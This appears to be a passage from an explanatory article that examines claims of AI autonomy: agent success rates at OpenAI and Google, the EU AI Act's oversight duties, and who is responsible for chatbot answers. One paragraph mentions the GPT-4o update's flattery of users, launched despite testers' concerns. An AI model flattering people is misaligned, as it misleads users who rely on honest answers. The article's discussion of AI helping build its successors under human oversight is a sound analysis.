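|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement since March may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For example, if researchers delegate one monitoring task for every three coding tasks of the hardest kind, the rates in the table give an overall success rate of about 39%. If they switch to equal numbers of each, the overall rate rises to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

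The 46% figure also excludes the work people do before and after each task. A researcher has to choose the task and check the result, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Research projects involve many tasks in a row. If five such tasks all had to succeed, and failures were independent, agents would complete all five unaided only about 2% of the time ($0.46^5 \approx 0.02$).

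Claims of autonomy also depend on whether "success" includes success with human help. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the company's September figures had needed a person to intervene. In its September post, OpenAI describes its "research intern" as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, which is more careful than calling it an "autonomous researcher".

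Google counts code changes instead of research tasks. AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still need a person's corrections, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's account of the company's October report. The share that engineers delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but a person still checks every change before release. The AI's share of the work is therefore more than 75% if we count code written, about 12% if we count changes delegated entirely to an agent, and zero if we count changes released without a person's check.

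Two measurements can't show how fast the delegated share is changing. It will reach half of all changes in about three and a half years if it keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each month, or in about 16 months if it keeps growing by the same percentage.

The same company's report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that AI research has not sped up significantly from end to end and that "humans remain involved" where parts of it are automated. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, likewise thinks the industry is "pretty far from the end state" of AI that improves itself (quoted in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*). A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement for the recent leap in Google's models but said people would continue to oversee it (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). These statements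 differ more in emphasis than in substance, because models can contribute a lot to their successors while people still run the process.

People's lead in choosing what to try may be shrinking. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, Infobae reports. These are recollections, and it is often hard to say who had an idea first, but they suggest that a strict division between human ideas and machine labor no longer holds in pretraining.

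An independent test found agents much weaker when nobody guided them. A team based at Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave agents six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in credits to answer them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them because of poor or invented data, and they finished with more than half the budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, a supervisor would have noticed early that the agents were failing to backtrack and to act on criticism.

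### Autonomy and oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires only limited autonomy for something to count as an AI system. It defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which its introductory notes explain as some independence from human involvement and some ability to work without human intervention. Under the definition, a system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a chatbot with fixed parameters still counts. A search engine's ranking system counts too, and training on people's judgments doesn't exclude either one.

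The Act also requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it while it is in use can understand its limits, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

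These duties don't apply yet. The first would have started in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties won't cover an ordinary web search or a chat about recipes, because neither is high-risk.

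The Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks and level of autonomy, among other things. A company therefore can't use autonomy to justify less oversight of a high-risk system, and if anything, a more autonomous system needs more oversight.

### Who is responsible for an answer that nobody chose?

A developer makes some chatbot replies more likely than others through its choice of training data, rater guidelines, system prompt and filters. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, and its developer expects a million conversations a day. The developer can't predict which users will get the bad advice, but it can expect about 100 cases a day. If it releases the chatbot anyway, those answers are partly a result of that decision.

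How much responsibility a developer bears depends on what it knew and could have done. OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI launched it anyway, so it bears considerable responsibility for the flattery. In the hot dog case, Thomas Germain wrote the falsehood, but Google let a summary rest on a single page, and its responsibility grew once it knew that people could exploit this. The raters bear much less responsibility because they apply rules that others wrote, often without being told how their ratings will be used.

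In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, contrary to the airline's policy. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this defense and ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal didn't need to find out whether anyone had written the answer, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

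Tying responsibility to steering could encourage companies to steer less. This problem arose in two US court cases. In 1991, a court ruled that CompuServe, which didn't review what appeared on its forums, wasn't liable for defamatory posts it didn't know about. In 1995, another court ruled that Prodigy could be liable for a user's posts, partly because it removed offensive messages. Congress changed the law the following year.

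A company's power to steer its system is the better basis for responsibility, whether or not it uses that power. A developer that could easily add a filter but decides not to is responsible for that choice. This standard also removes the incentive to avoid collecting feedback, because a company can't escape responsibility by ignoring its chatbot's mistakes.

### What to ask about a claim of autonomy

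In April 2026, Pichai wrote that Google's engineers were directing "fully autonomous digital task forces". The same post says engineers approve the AI-generated code that makes up 75% of the company's new code, according to Hindustan Times' *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* (2026). Both can be true only if "fully autonomous" covers the stretch between an engineer's assignment and an engineer's approval. A few questions would bring that out, for Google or for any other company:

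- Which part of the work happens without people: choosing the task, doing it, checking it or repairing it afterwards?
- Who counts as a person stepping in? Presto counted restaurant staff and left out the workers abroad.
- What share of all cases finish without help, including the ones that customers abandon, and who decided which cases to give to the system?
- If someone approves the result, how often do they catch a mistake that was planted to test them?
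- Whose judgments trained the system, and did anyone else's judgments test it?
- Who can change its behavior after release, how quickly, and would users find out?
- How long would it go on working as well if all these people stopped?
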